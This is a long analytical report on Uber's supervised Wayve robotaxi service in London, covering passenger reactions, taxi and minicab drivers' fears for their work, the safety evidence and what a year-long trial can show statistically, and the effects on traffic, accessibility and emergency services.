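- September 2026, customer trip: An unnamed British journalist had a largely smooth ride through central London, with one intervention, according to Arise News.

The customer trip is the most useful of these, although Arise News reported it second-hand. The car coped with traffic near a demonstration outside Parliament, with roadworks and with a cyclist at a mini-roundabout. Then, on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply and set off an alarm inside, and the safety driver took over. Wayve said this was the driver's own decision and that it was confident its system would have handled the situation. Wayve may be right, but the driver took over too early for the ride to show it.

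A handful of rides with two interventions is too small a sample to estimate how often interventions happen. Reporters may also leave out minor ones, and a company demonstrating its car can presumably influence the route and the time of day. The previews and demonstrations show that Wayve's cars could give visitors a mostly uneventful trip through difficult streets, but they show much less about how an ordinary customer's trip would go, for example on a wet Friday night.

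Russell's ride shows that a passenger can enjoy the trip without supporting the service. She had no complaint about the driving, but she saw "huge issues" with possible job losses and worried about more congestion. Her objections were to what a large fleet might do to the city, so a better ride would not have changed her mind. She was more hopeful about using the vehicles in outer London to take people to stations.

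Wayve is hoping for roughly that reaction, "dull". City AM's *Wayve: London robotaxis will make passengers forget there’s no driver* quoted the company's Kaity Fischer as saying, before the launch, that first-time riders film the steering wheel and then, "about three minutes in", go back to their phones. Fischer was describing her own company's passengers, but Russell's reaction fits her description. No ride in London has yet tested whether people would relax as quickly with an empty driver's seat.

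CBS News also filmed a reporter trying one of the cars in the launch week, but there seem to be no reliable accounts from paying passengers who are not journalists. The best evidence of what other customers think would be Uber's data on how often they accept a Wayve car and how they rate it. Uber gave no acceptance rate, average rating or trip count at the launch, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

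An acceptance rate would be the most direct measure of willingness to take a supervised ride, but Uber would have to report it separately for people on the interest list and other customers. Suppose 70% of offers go to people on the list, who accept 95% of them, and other customers accept half. The overall rate would be about 82%, which could be mistaken for broad public approval even though half of the customers who had not volunteered declined the car. Ratings have a similar problem, because people who switch to an ordinary car never rate the Wayve one.

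The share of riders who accept another Wayve car after their first trip would be a better measure of demand than the number of trips, because it would help separate people who like the service from people who only wanted to try it once. The number of trips would mostly reflect how many cars Uber had on the road.

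## What taxi and minicab drivers fear for their work

Robotaxis threaten London's two groups of drivers in different ways. Minicab drivers who work through Uber compete with the Wayve cars for bookings on the same app. Black-cab drivers can also pick people up in the street, which Uber's cars aren't allowed to do. Most of the warnings about jobs have come from unions that represent minicab drivers, although the black-cab trade has been fighting Uber for much longer.

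### How exposed each trade is

| | Black-cab drivers | Private hire drivers on Uber |
|---|---|---|
| How they find passengers | Street hails, taxi ranks and apps | Bookings in Uber's app |
| What it takes to qualify | The Knowledge, which takes years | A private hire licence, with much easier tests |
| Who sets the fare | TfL, through the meter | Uber |
| How a Wayve car competes with them | For people who might have taken a cab | For the same request in the same app |

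Many Uber customers will presumably take whichever arrives first, a Wayve car or an ordinary minicab, so minicab drivers could lose trips to robotaxis even when customers don't ask for one.

Street hailing gives black-cab drivers some protection, but many also take bookings through apps, including Freenow, which is preparing a London robotaxi service with Lyft and Baidu. A cab driver who depends on Freenow could be in much the same position as a minicab driver on Uber.

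The cab trade also defends itself by pointing to the service that drivers give. "There's nothing like us," Frank O'Beirne, who has driven a black cab for 14 years, told the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *Self-driving taxis hit London*). He described taking two blind passengers to a restaurant near Leicester Square. He parked at a rank, walked them across the street and found the restaurant in the basement of a casino.

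London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, made a similar point in a written answer that TaxiPoint reported in August in *Mayor says London black cabs offer ‘unique service’*. He listed local expertise, help with luggage and support for older or disabled customers, and said this care "could be difficult to replicate in an automated vehicle". He also said the scale and timing of any effect on jobs were uncertain.

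This argument is strong for passengers who need help and visitors who want to ask questions, but much weaker for somebody going home alone with no luggage. It also applies to minicabs, because disabled passengers rely on their drivers too. The Knowledge may not protect black-cab drivers much either, since it did not stop customers from switching to Uber drivers who follow a satnav.

### What drivers' organisations said, and when

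Most of the statements on record came before the launch, and several concerned driverless cars in general.

- February 2026: Steve McNamara, general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black-cab drivers, called self-driving taxis "a solution looking for a problem". The remark came a little over six months before Uber's launch.
- 9 June: Members of the GMB union, which organises private hire drivers among many other workers, heard at their conference that robotaxis put more than 300,000 jobs at risk. They voted to ask the government for a law to protect taxi and private hire drivers against both job losses and lower earnings, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*.
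- 24 June: Private hire drivers from the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) repeatedly interrupted a meeting of the London Assembly Transport Committee at which Waymo and Wayve were giving evidence. The committee had to pause several times before security officers removed the drivers, as TaxiPoint reported in *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL*.
- 15 July: The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) called on Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, to halt the trials as a priority. Its general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, said that London was "nowhere near ready for driverless taxis", in Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*.
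- 5 August: GMB called self-driving robotaxis in London a "worrying development" on the day that the Assembly's committee responded to TfL's licences for the Wayve cars.
- August: The IWGB began a petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, which it later updated to cite the Assembly's October report.
- Launch week, September: Phil Farrelly, the black-cab driver in the report that The Irish Times carried, predicted that the robotaxi would be a novelty.
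- 12 October: GMB welcomed the Assembly committee's report and its call for a transition plan, in GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*.

The Financial Times also covered the cab trade's resistance in August. *U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija* (Matanović, 2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list that draws on the Financial Times, described drivers preparing to fight robotaxis as they had fought Uber. Cab drivers had been watching Waymo's test cars for about six months and doubted that they would fit into London's traffic. This article too appeared before the launch, and it described Waymo and Wayve as racing each other to offer driverless rides.

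There is good evidence of what drivers' organisations think about driverless service, but very little of how working drivers have reacted to the 15 supervised cars. Farrelly's comment is one of the few about the launch itself, and it concerned demand more than jobs.

The organisations also want different things. The IWGB wants Khan and TfL to refuse driverless cars altogether. The ADCU's Ioanitescu asked for independent evidence that the cars are safer than a professional driver before they carry paying passengers. GMB accepts that the service may come and wants retraining and new jobs arranged beforehand.

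Alex Marshall, the IWGB's president, told drivers in June that their counterparts in Texas and New York had "already halted the rollout". Uber runs a robotaxi service in Dallas, which seems to contradict his claim about Texas.

Protesters in June complained that the committee had not invited licensed drivers to take part in the meeting. But the committee did hear from the trade during its inquiry. Its chair, Caroline Russell, wrote in the foreword to the October report that private hire drivers had told members they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods".

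### What the large job figures count

The numbers in these statements are counts of current drivers, not forecasts of job losses. GMB's 300,000 is roughly the whole national private hire workforce. For London, the ADCU put the number of licensed private hire drivers at more than 105,000, while Khan told the Assembly in June that there were 120,000, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. This is a guess, but Khan's number may include London's black-cab drivers, who number about 17,000.

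The reported layoffs at Uber concerned office staff, so they are not evidence about drivers' fears for their work. Uber's drivers in Britain are legally "workers", with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay, but they are not employees on fixed hours. If robotaxis took their trips, Uber would not need to dismiss anybody, because drivers would wait longer between bookings until some quit.

That is why GMB's conference mentioned earnings as well as jobs. Suppose a driver takes £1,000 a week in fares and spends £400 on the car, insurance and other costs, leaving £600. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips and the costs stay the same, the driver is left with £500, about 17% less, even though the number of licensed drivers has not changed.

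Robotaxis will put large numbers of London drivers out of work only if they can work in the city without a driver, cost less than drivers do, take existing trips instead of creating new ones, and grow quickly in number. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

### Whether driverless cars will work in London

Waymo already carries passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel. McNamara doubts that the technology will have any advantage in London, where the tangled street plan dates back to the Romans and pedestrians may legally cross wherever they like. "It's virtually impossible to drive anywhere" without somebody walking in front of you, McNamara told the Associated Press.

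Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic, argues in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) that a cautious car will never get through the crowds that cross the road outside Holborn Underground station all day. He calls this the Holborn problem and predicts that the cars will prove unworkable. He also describes cycling past a test car that had stopped in a single-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a parking car was in its way.

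A single stuck car is weak evidence, and software can improve. The crowds are a stronger objection, but only on certain streets at certain hours. A robotaxi that cannot get past Holborn station at six in the evening might still manage most trips in Croydon or Ealing. The cars would then fail mainly where black cabs do much of their business, and minicab drivers in outer London would face most of the competition.

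If Wolmar is right that the cars are unworkable, drivers have little reason to fear for their jobs. The IWGB and the ADCU argue that the technology is unsafe and that it threatens tens of thousands of livelihoods. Both can be true if the cars become good enough to win permits and customers but still drive worse than professional drivers. But evidence that the cars fail often would strengthen the unions' argument about safety and weaken the one about jobs.

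### Whether they will cost less than drivers

Nobody has sold a driverless trip in London, and there seem to be no published figures for what one costs. There is indirect evidence in the IWGB's petition, which says that Uber has committed £10 billion to driverless cars and that the companies are building the loss of drivers' jobs into their long-term projections. An investment of that size would show that Uber expects the cars to be profitable, but it could be wrong, and it has already given up on one self-driving project.

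The same petition says that drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. If that is true, their low pay makes them harder to undercut. Suppose a driver earns £12 an hour after paying for the car and completes two trips an hour. Removing the driver saves £6 a trip, so the robotaxi is cheaper only if its sensors and other technology, remote staff and cleaning together cost less than that. If the driver earned £24 an hour, the limit would be £12 a trip.

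Robotaxi fares may not reflect the cost of the trip. Chan reported that Waymo officials said the company's London prices would be competitive and in line with the market, but also that it can often charge a premium. A company could also sell rides at a loss for several years to win customers, and drivers would lose work during those years even if robotaxis never became cheaper to run.

### Whose trips they would take

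The companies say robotaxis will add to London's existing transport. "We're not here to replace anyone," Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher told the Associated Press, describing robotaxis as another option for people who will still take black cabs when it suits them. Wayve's Alex Kendall called them another choice "alongside the Tube, cycling, walking". Kevin Vincent, who directs a centre for autonomous vehicle research at Coventry University, thought robotaxis were best suited to filling gaps in public transport, for example in villages that have lost their buses.

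Khan was less sure. Alex Wilson, a Reform UK member of the Assembly, had asked what driverless cars would do to black cabs. In a written answer published on 4 December 2025, Khan said there was no real evidence yet of the effect on taxi use in London, but that automated services could draw trips away from taxis and private hire vehicles (Highways News, *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*).

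The design of Uber's service is some evidence for the drivers' view. Uber sends the Wayve car to people who request an ordinary ride, at the ordinary price, so a driver would probably have taken most of those trips otherwise, apart from trips made just to try the car. A village service of the kind Vincent described might have no driver to displace, but nobody has launched one in London.

Uber's own arrival in 2012 is the closest precedent, and it suggests that a new service can enlarge the market and still take work from existing drivers. London had about 65,000 licensed private hire drivers then and more than 110,000 five years later. Cheap rides booked through an app clearly created many new trips. Yet the number of black-cab drivers fell from about 25,000 in the mid-2010s to about 17,000 by 2025.

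In an October 2025 letter, the London Assembly Transport Committee told TfL that app-based operators had "irreversibly changed" the trade. It blamed the steep fall in the number of taxi drivers on TfL and government policy that had been slow to catch up. In its reply, TfL acknowledged that the numbers of licensed taxis and taxi drivers had fallen. On the committee's account, faster regulation might have softened the technology's effect on the cab trade.

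Cab drivers blocked streets in protest against Uber, and they have since backed a £250 million lawsuit against the company. TfL refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, but Uber won it back in court both times. Drivers who hope TfL will refuse robotaxis therefore have reason to doubt that a refusal would last, although the law on driverless permits is different.

For drivers, the most important difference from Uber's earlier growth is that a growing driverless fleet needs mechanics, cleaners and remote staff, but no drivers. Uber needed more drivers as it grew, so somebody who lost work in one part of the trade could move to another. Many of the people now at risk took up driving because of that growth, and another boom in cheap rides would not help them in the same way.

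### How quickly the fleets could grow

The fifteen Wayve cars now on Uber's app equal about 0.03% of the 45,000 other drivers Kersley counted there, and each still has a paid driver. The supervised service has therefore taken almost no work away from drivers, and Uber's other drivers would struggle to notice its effect on their bookings.

The longer-term fear remains, because the safety drivers are there partly to help the companies show that the cars can run without them. The number of cars on the road in the first year is also a poor guide to the number in the tenth.

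Drivers have to make decisions now that depend on how common driverless cars will become. A student who began the Knowledge in late 2026 might not qualify until about 2030, and would then hope to work for decades. A minicab driver who borrows to buy an electric car may take five years to repay the loan. Even a moderate chance that driverless cars will be common by then could put people off joining the trade, long before drivers lose any trips to them.

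Waymo tried to calm such fears in January by pointing to San Francisco, where it had operated 1,000 vehicles in total since opening its full service in 2024. A robotaxi can work day and night except when charging. If each one did the work of two drivers, 1,000 of them in London would do the work of 2,000 people, or about 2% of the city's private hire drivers.

But London has about eleven times as many people as San Francisco. A proportionate fleet would have about 11,000 cars and do the work of 22,000 drivers, a fifth of the total. This comparison is crude, because Waymo's cars also serve places outside San Francisco and London has much better public transport. Still, Waymo built up its existing fleet in under two years, so the fleet's current size offers little reassurance to a driver with a five-year loan.

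Regulation could slow this down. Wright (2026) noted in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that no company had applied for a driverless permit in London by mid-October. TfL was drafting guidance that might cover the number of cars. Khan had asked in June whether there should be a limit, and the Assembly's October report recommended letting local authorities set one. In October 2025, before the robotaxi service began, the committee had already called for a cap on vehicles to help existing drivers (London Assembly, *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry*, 2025).

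A cap would protect drivers only if TfL could enforce it, and its powers over driverless services are limited. The cap would also have to cover driverless cars. If TfL capped only minicabs, it could limit the number of drivers while robotaxi fleets grew.

Of the four conditions, the drivers' case is strongest on whose trips the cars would take, at least while the cars are offered through Uber's ordinary ride types. It is weakest on cost, where hardly anyone outside the companies can check the figures.

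### What companies and politicians have offered

Uber's answer is a mixed fleet, in which human drivers and self-driving cars share the same app. The company has practical reasons to keep human drivers for some time. Demand for rides rises and falls, and a company with enough robotaxis for Saturday night would have many idle on Tuesday morning. Human drivers bring their own cars, and Uber pays them nothing while they wait for a booking, so they are a cheap way to meet peak demand.

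A mixed fleet could still leave drivers worse off. If robotaxis took the steady trips and human drivers got the peak-time work, Uber could truthfully say that it still used thousands of drivers, even though many of them could no longer earn a full week's money. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that the company expected to have more human drivers and couriers over the next five to seven years because it was growing, but that displacement would be a real issue in 10 to 15 years.

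Ministers have mostly argued that new jobs will appear. According to Matanović, Jonathan Reynolds told the Financial Times in July that innovation creates opportunities and that accepting change is the way to preserve good jobs. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, has claimed that self-driving vehicles will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar dismisses that figure as coming from a "hapless consultancy report" and says Alexander never explained how the jobs would be created.

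Even if the number is right, it counts only the jobs created, not the driving jobs lost, so it can't show whether there would be more work or less overall. The new jobs may also go to different people. A minicab driver in his fifties seems an unlikely candidate to write driving software, though he might well run a depot or help stuck cars from a control room.

Khan has tried to take a position between the unions and the companies. In the December 2025 answer, he wrote that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods" and promised to work with industry and unions. In June 2026, the Labour Assembly member Elly Baker asked him what the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce was doing about private hire drivers. Khan said that the independent taskforce, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, was considering the question. He said that the drivers' work "could be automated" and that "we cannot pretend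 it is not happening". He called himself neither an alarmist nor an evangelical.

Khan recognises the problem in these answers, but he does not commit himself to much. He does not say how many job losses he would regard as too many, and he names no sum of money for drivers who lose their jobs. The £12 million he had recently announced for AI training was for small businesses.

The London Assembly Transport Committee went further in October, when Russell wrote in its report that TfL should seek "a fair transition and funding for this sector". GMB had been asking the Department for Transport and TfL for such a plan. It wants them to start on it before any driverless service begins, and to include retraining and help finding other work. The ADCU, in its evidence to the committee, had asked for a "just transition" that drivers could enforce in law.

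Baker responded to the report by saying that London must not be "afraid to say no to robocabs" if it can't meet the needs of everyone in the city. Her Assembly colleague Bassam Mahfouz had told PHTM in June that existing drivers needed "jobs to feed their families".

The difference between a plan and a legal right matters because drivers in both trades have little protection if they lose their work. Statutory redundancy pay is only for employees, so self-employed black-cab drivers and Uber drivers with worker status get none. Any scheme to support drivers would also need rules on who qualifies. A driver who stops because bookings have dried up can't easily prove that robotaxis were the cause, so a scheme that required such proof would pay very few people. A levy on each driverless trip could raise money as the fleets grew, but it would raise the least at the start, when drivers would need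 to begin retraining.

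## Whether the cars are safe and useful on London's streets

People arguing about jobs often assume that driverless cars will be good enough to replace drivers. In the summer of 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee examined whether they would be, and whether London should want them. It questioned academics and transport planners on 9 June, companies, cyclists and disability groups on 24 June, and TfL in July. In October it concluded that it had not heard "sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services", as Wright reported.

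One of the first witnesses was Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL. *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026) quotes his worry that people always start by asking whether the cars are safe and so "move away from the question of whether they are useful". The two questions can have different answers, since a car that never hits anybody might still hold up a bus full of people.

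### What the companies claim about safety

techUK (2026), which represents British technology companies, gave the boldest figures in its response to the committee. It said that human error plays a part in 88% of collisions in Great Britain, and that self-driving cars abroad have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver. It added that companies had been testing in London since 2017 "without serious incident".

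Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles* reports that witnesses from Wayve and Waymo made similar claims at the 24 June hearing. Sarah Gates of Wayve said the company had never had a serious incident in the UK, where it has operated since 2018. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo said its data showed the cars were making roads safer, and that outside experts had reviewed and verified the data.

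Gates also used the 88% figure, but she said it was the share of accidents to which tiredness, emotion, distraction or intoxication contributed. That is a stronger claim than techUK's, because human error also includes misjudging a gap or failing to notice a cyclist. Replacing the driver with software removes the risk of drunk driving, but the software can still misjudge a gap. The 88% is the share of collisions in which a person made a mistake, and nobody knows how many of those collisions a computer would have avoided without causing others.

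The 82% figure is better evidence because it compares actual crashes. But it presumably describes Waymo's cars, since Waymo has by far the most driverless miles in America. Wayve's cars have different software, fewer kinds of sensor and no HD map, and Wayve has not run a public service without a driver anywhere. Its clean record in Britain reflects both the software and the safety drivers.

### Why American results may not carry over

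The London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that results from American cities would hold on London's complex road network. The obvious reason is the one the black-cab trade gives, that London's streets are tangled and pedestrians cross wherever they like. Waymo drives a great deal in places like Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the roads are wider and fewer people walk, though it also drives in San Francisco, which is crowded like London.

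How safe the cars seem also depends on which human drivers they are compared with. The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) notes sceptics' complaint that self-driving and human-driven cars are often not compared like for like. More than twice as many people die per mile on American roads as on British ones, so the average American driver is easier to beat on safety than the average British one.

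Professional drivers may be even harder to outperform on safety. A study by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The rate at which Waymo's cars were involved in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times that of the New York drivers, and more than three times as high as theirs in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Witherite Law.

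This is weak evidence. It comes second-hand from a law firm, and the study compares Waymo's cars in several cities with drivers in another, the same fault it criticises in other comparisons. Traffic in much of New York is also slow, and crashes at low speed do less damage. But the study shows how much the choice of comparison matters, because the same cars can look much safer than ordinary motorists and more dangerous than New York cab drivers. In London, the cars should be compared with minicab and black-cab drivers, whose trips they would take, but there seems to be no published crash rate per mile for those drivers.

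The committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. He questioned the companies' safety claims. According to Wolmar, Tumlin described cars so cautious that they stop in the middle of the road, unable to determine what to do next, and reported repeated trouble with emergency vehicles. Wolmar concludes that the companies define safety too narrowly, as avoiding collisions. A stalled robotaxi can delay an ambulance or push a cyclist out into traffic without hitting anyone, and its crash record would not reflect this. He adds that people who switch from public transport to robotaxis face greater risk, because travelling by car is more dangerous.

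Tumlin left the agency at the end of 2024, and the software has changed since, so some of his examples may be out of date. But San Francisco's problems have continued. In May 2026 seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), and Waymo temporarily restricted its cars' use of freeways. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts.

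Professor Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick sees the supervised rides as a way to gather evidence from London. He argued in his launch-day comments for the university that "we can only regulate or refine what we already understand". That is a good reason to start, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

An overall crash rate can also hide differences between groups of people. Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of the 24 June hearing, reports that committee members heard concerns that the cars might detect children less reliably than adults, or people of some ethnicities less reliably than others. Khastgir said that regulators knew about the problem and that training data had to represent the people on the street, including their clothing and hairstyles.

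Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign raised the danger of cars pulling into cycle lanes to drop off passengers. Loewenstein replied that Waymo's sensors cover the area all around the car. This helps the car avoid hitting cyclists, but a car that stops in a cycle lane still blocks it.

### What a year of supervised driving can prove

TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year. If each drove 100 miles every day, the fleet would cover about 550,000 miles. The real total will probably be lower, because cars need repairs and perhaps only 12 were working at the launch.

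If nobody is hurt in that time, the risk is still not zero, because even a fairly dangerous car can get through a year by luck. But a clean year would be surprising if the true injury rate were high enough, so it puts a rough upper limit on that rate. If injuries happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 550,000 miles, the limit is about 5.5 injuries per million miles, or 5,500 per billion.

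The Department for Transport's figures for 2024 work out at roughly five deaths and 380 casualties of any severity per billion vehicle miles in Great Britain.

| | Deaths | All casualties |
|---|---|---|
| National rate per billion miles | 5 | 380 |
| Number expected in the trial at that rate | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Upper limit per billion miles after a year with none | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Upper limit compared with the national rate | 1,100 times as high | 14 times as high |
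| Miles without one needed to bring the limit down to the national rate | 600 million | 8 million |
| Time 15 cars would take to drive that far | 1,100 years | 14 years |

A year without a death would be almost no evidence that the robotaxis are safe, because 15 ordinary cars would almost certainly not kill anybody in a year either. A year without an injury would be only slightly stronger evidence, because at the national rate 15 ordinary cars would have about a four-in-five chance of going a year without one.

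London has more injuries per mile than the country as a whole, so the trial is slightly more informative than the table suggests. But even if the local rate were three times the national one, ordinary cars would still be more likely than not to go a year without an injury, and the 15 Wayve cars would need almost five injury-free years to show that they matched that rate. The comparison is rough because the national figures count injured people across all traffic, while the trial would count crashes involving particular cars.

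A single injury would not prove the cars unsafe either. At the national rate, 15 ordinary cars would have about a one in five chance of injuring at least one person in a year.

By April, Waymo had driven 170 million miles without anybody at the wheel, about 300 times what Uber's fleet could cover in a year. At British rates, ordinary traffic would produce about 65 casualties over that distance but less than one death. So Waymo has enough data to draw some conclusions about injuries, but few about deaths.

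The safety driver makes the London results harder to interpret. A driver can make the software look safer than it is by preventing a crash, or worse by taking over needlessly. A driver can also cause a crash that the software would have avoided. A year without crashes would therefore be evidence of how safe the software is with a driver, but the companies want to launch it without one.

Interventions are at least common enough to count. If the drivers take over once every 1,000 miles, they will do so about 550 times in the year. If one intervention in 20 prevented a crash, the software alone would have crashed about 27 times, or once every 20,000 miles. If one in 100 did, it would have crashed five or six times, or once every 100,000 miles. The estimated crash rate therefore changes fivefold depending on which interventions somebody judges necessary. Engineers can replay the recordings in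 a simulator to see what the car would have done, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted.

The company normally makes these judgements itself. Professor Jack Stilgoe of University College London told the committee that companies should not "mark their own homework". He wanted the law to make them share information about near misses as well as crashes. Nick Reed, a transport consultant who advises the Department for Transport on science, warned of a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know and what regulators can see.

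The national code of practice for trials helps only a little. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a government official's letter to the committee, explains that under the code companies should record data, keep a safety case and support the sharing of safety information. The code is not legally binding, though a court may consider a breach. The committee recommended comprehensive data-sharing. There appears to be no published intervention rate for Uber's London cars.

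### Incidents in London so far

There seem to be no public reports of a crash, traffic offence or obstruction involving one of Uber's Wayve cars between the launch and early December 2026. The closest reported incident was the sharp stop beside a parked van on a customer's trip, when the safety driver took over. A scrape or traffic fine could easily have gone unreported, because there are so few cars and the companies are required to publish so little.

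The London incidents that did make the news involved Waymo's test cars, which also had staff behind the wheel. In April one drove into a crime scene in Harlesden where police were dealing with a double stabbing, according to Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning*. Late on 27 June another collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road while trying to turn right across oncoming traffic.

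O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ... hellscape*, describes how a photograph of the second incident spread online and many people took it as conclusive proof that the cars are dangerous. The photograph doesn't prove this, because it can't show whether the software or the person was steering, or who was at fault, and one collision is little evidence of how often the cars crash. Four weeks later techUK published its claim that testing had produced no serious incident, which may still be true if nobody was badly hurt.

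Highways News also reported that Westminster City Council's chief transport adviser had warned the council in March that self-driving cars could "behave unexpectedly", and perhaps crash, if foliage hid a road sign from their sensors. The warning was about Waymo's trials, but it may apply more strongly to Wayve, whose software has no detailed map that would show the hidden sign.

### Traffic and buses

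In its call for evidence, the committee used three aims from the Mayor's Transport Strategy to judge whether the cars would be useful: no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, 10% to 15% less traffic, and 80% of trips made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport (London Assembly, 2026). A robotaxi trip, like any other car trip, counts against the third aim.

Ableman thought that, at best, robotaxis would be another private hire fleet, but one that could keep growing without finding drivers. *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) predicts that companies will send their cars to the busiest places, because the money is there. The cars would then delay the buses, some bus passengers would give up and drive, and the buses would get slower still. In her foreword to the report, Caroline Russell, who chairs the committee, also warned about delayed buses and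 blocked junctions.

Empty running makes this worse. If a robotaxi is empty for 40% of its mileage, a five-mile trip puts about 8.3 miles of driving on the road. The trip adds no traffic if it replaces one in a minicab that runs empty just as often. It adds 3.3 miles if the passenger would otherwise have driven, and the full 8.3 if they would have caught a bus, which would have run anyway. The effect on traffic therefore depends mostly on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which nobody yet knows for London.

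The companies replied that they have every reason to keep their cars full, since an empty car earns nothing. They also played down the number of cars. Wayve expected "dozens, not hundreds" in the pilot phase, according to Wright in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*. Gates suggested that the cars could meet unmet need in outer London and replace some car-club vehicles. Loewenstein said cars that always keep to the speed limit would have a "calming" effect on other drivers.

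The point about empty cars is only partly reassuring. A company pays for the electricity and wear on an empty mile, but not for the time everybody behind the car loses. It may be cheaper to keep a car circling near a busy station than to park it. The promise to keep the number of cars small is convincing for now, but it covers only the pilot. Ableman himself said that London had time to get the rules right because the technology is still expensive, and that the danger would come when it got cheap.

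O'Malley argues that Britain can solve the problem of congestion from self-driving cars. One way would be to charge for each mile driven, including empty ones. London's existing Congestion Charge is a flat daily fee, so it comes to very little per trip for a busy robotaxi. More modestly, the committee asked that TfL make companies monitor their empty miles. Uber's present service hardly adds to traffic, because a Wayve car usually replaces an ordinary minicab.

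Ableman proposed using the technology for public transport instead. Oslo has been running trials since 2019 in which small self-driving vehicles connect poorly served areas to rail and bus hubs, under the public transport authority's name. He suggested that TfL decide where such vehicles would help, then hire companies to run them. Keith Prince, an Assembly member, thought trials could be useful in Havering and Redbridge, where travelling between suburbs is often difficult.

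This fits the Mayor's targets better but is harder to pay for. The areas with the worst public transport tend to have fewer passengers, which is one reason their buses are poor. A private company has little reason to start there, so TfL would probably have to subsidise the service. Ableman also noted that Oslo has had some years with no road deaths or serious injuries, but a few small trials can't explain that.

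In early December the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport. Business groups are keener to get started, and BusinessLDN (2026) told the committee that a clear route to market would improve connectivity and productivity. Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, told it that the opportunities were still "unproven", according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*.

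### Disabled passengers

None of the cars on trial in London can take a passenger who stays in a wheelchair, and the companies plan to remove the driver, who might help somebody get in. Russell raised both points in her foreword. All black cabs have ramps, but most minicabs don't, so Uber's Wayve cars are no worse than the cars they replace at carrying passengers in wheelchairs.

techUK's answer is that driverless cars would give more independence to older and disabled Londoners who can't drive. This could well be true for a blind person who walks easily and would like to travel without depending on a stranger. It does nothing for somebody whose powered wheelchair won't fit through the door. "Disabled people" covers both, and a company could truthfully advertise the first benefit while leaving the second person at the kerb.

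At the 24 June hearing, Navi Sunnia of the campaign group Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers said the benefits would come only if companies designed for disabled people from the start. They asked for automatic ramps, wheelchair fixings and handholds that people can reach. They also wanted disabled people to take part in design and testing, and said TfL had so far done little to consult them.

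Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, reports that other campaigners consider the technology a diversion from making public transport accessible. An accessible robotaxi would not make up for a station without a lift, since it carries one party at a time and will probably cost more than the Tube. But companies would be spending their own money on the cars, and that money would not otherwise go on lifts. The objection is stronger against a scheme that TfL paid for, including one like Oslo's.

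A mixed fleet might help, because the app could send a driver with a suitable vehicle to anyone who needed one. That works only if enough of those drivers keep working. If robotaxis took most of the easy trips, people who relied on human help could wait longer for it.

### Passengers in trouble

The committee heard no "convincing proposals" for protecting passengers during an assault, medical emergency or coercion. In August, Russell had already told the London Assembly's press office that questions about safeguarding were a reason for TfL not to consent to driverless service yet.

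In the supervised cars, the safety driver can stop and call for help. Passengers in a driverless car would have to rely on cameras, a help button and staff in a control room. California now requires two-way communication inside each robotaxi, according to GrowSF. A voice link would help a passenger with chest pains who can still speak, but it would be less useful to someone who has collapsed, or to a teenager sitting beside an adult who has told them to keep quiet. In those cases, staff would have to notice the problem on camera, and constant watching would raise privacy objections.

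The best reply is that a robotaxi has no driver who could assault or harass passengers, so some would feel safer in one. This doesn't help when the threat comes from another passenger, or from somebody who steps in front of the car to make it stop.

### Emergency services

Ambulance crews and police officers often need drivers to do something unusual, like mounting the kerb or reversing out of a street. A human driver can follow a shout or a wave. The committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions" between driverless cars and the emergency services, and called for stronger liaison between the services and the companies. Wolmar mentions an incident in London involving ambulances but gives no details.

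Waymo says it has already begun this work. Its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told City AM that "when you have 100 cars, you have to integrate with local police," and that the company had spent several months talking to the emergency services (Koopman, *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*).

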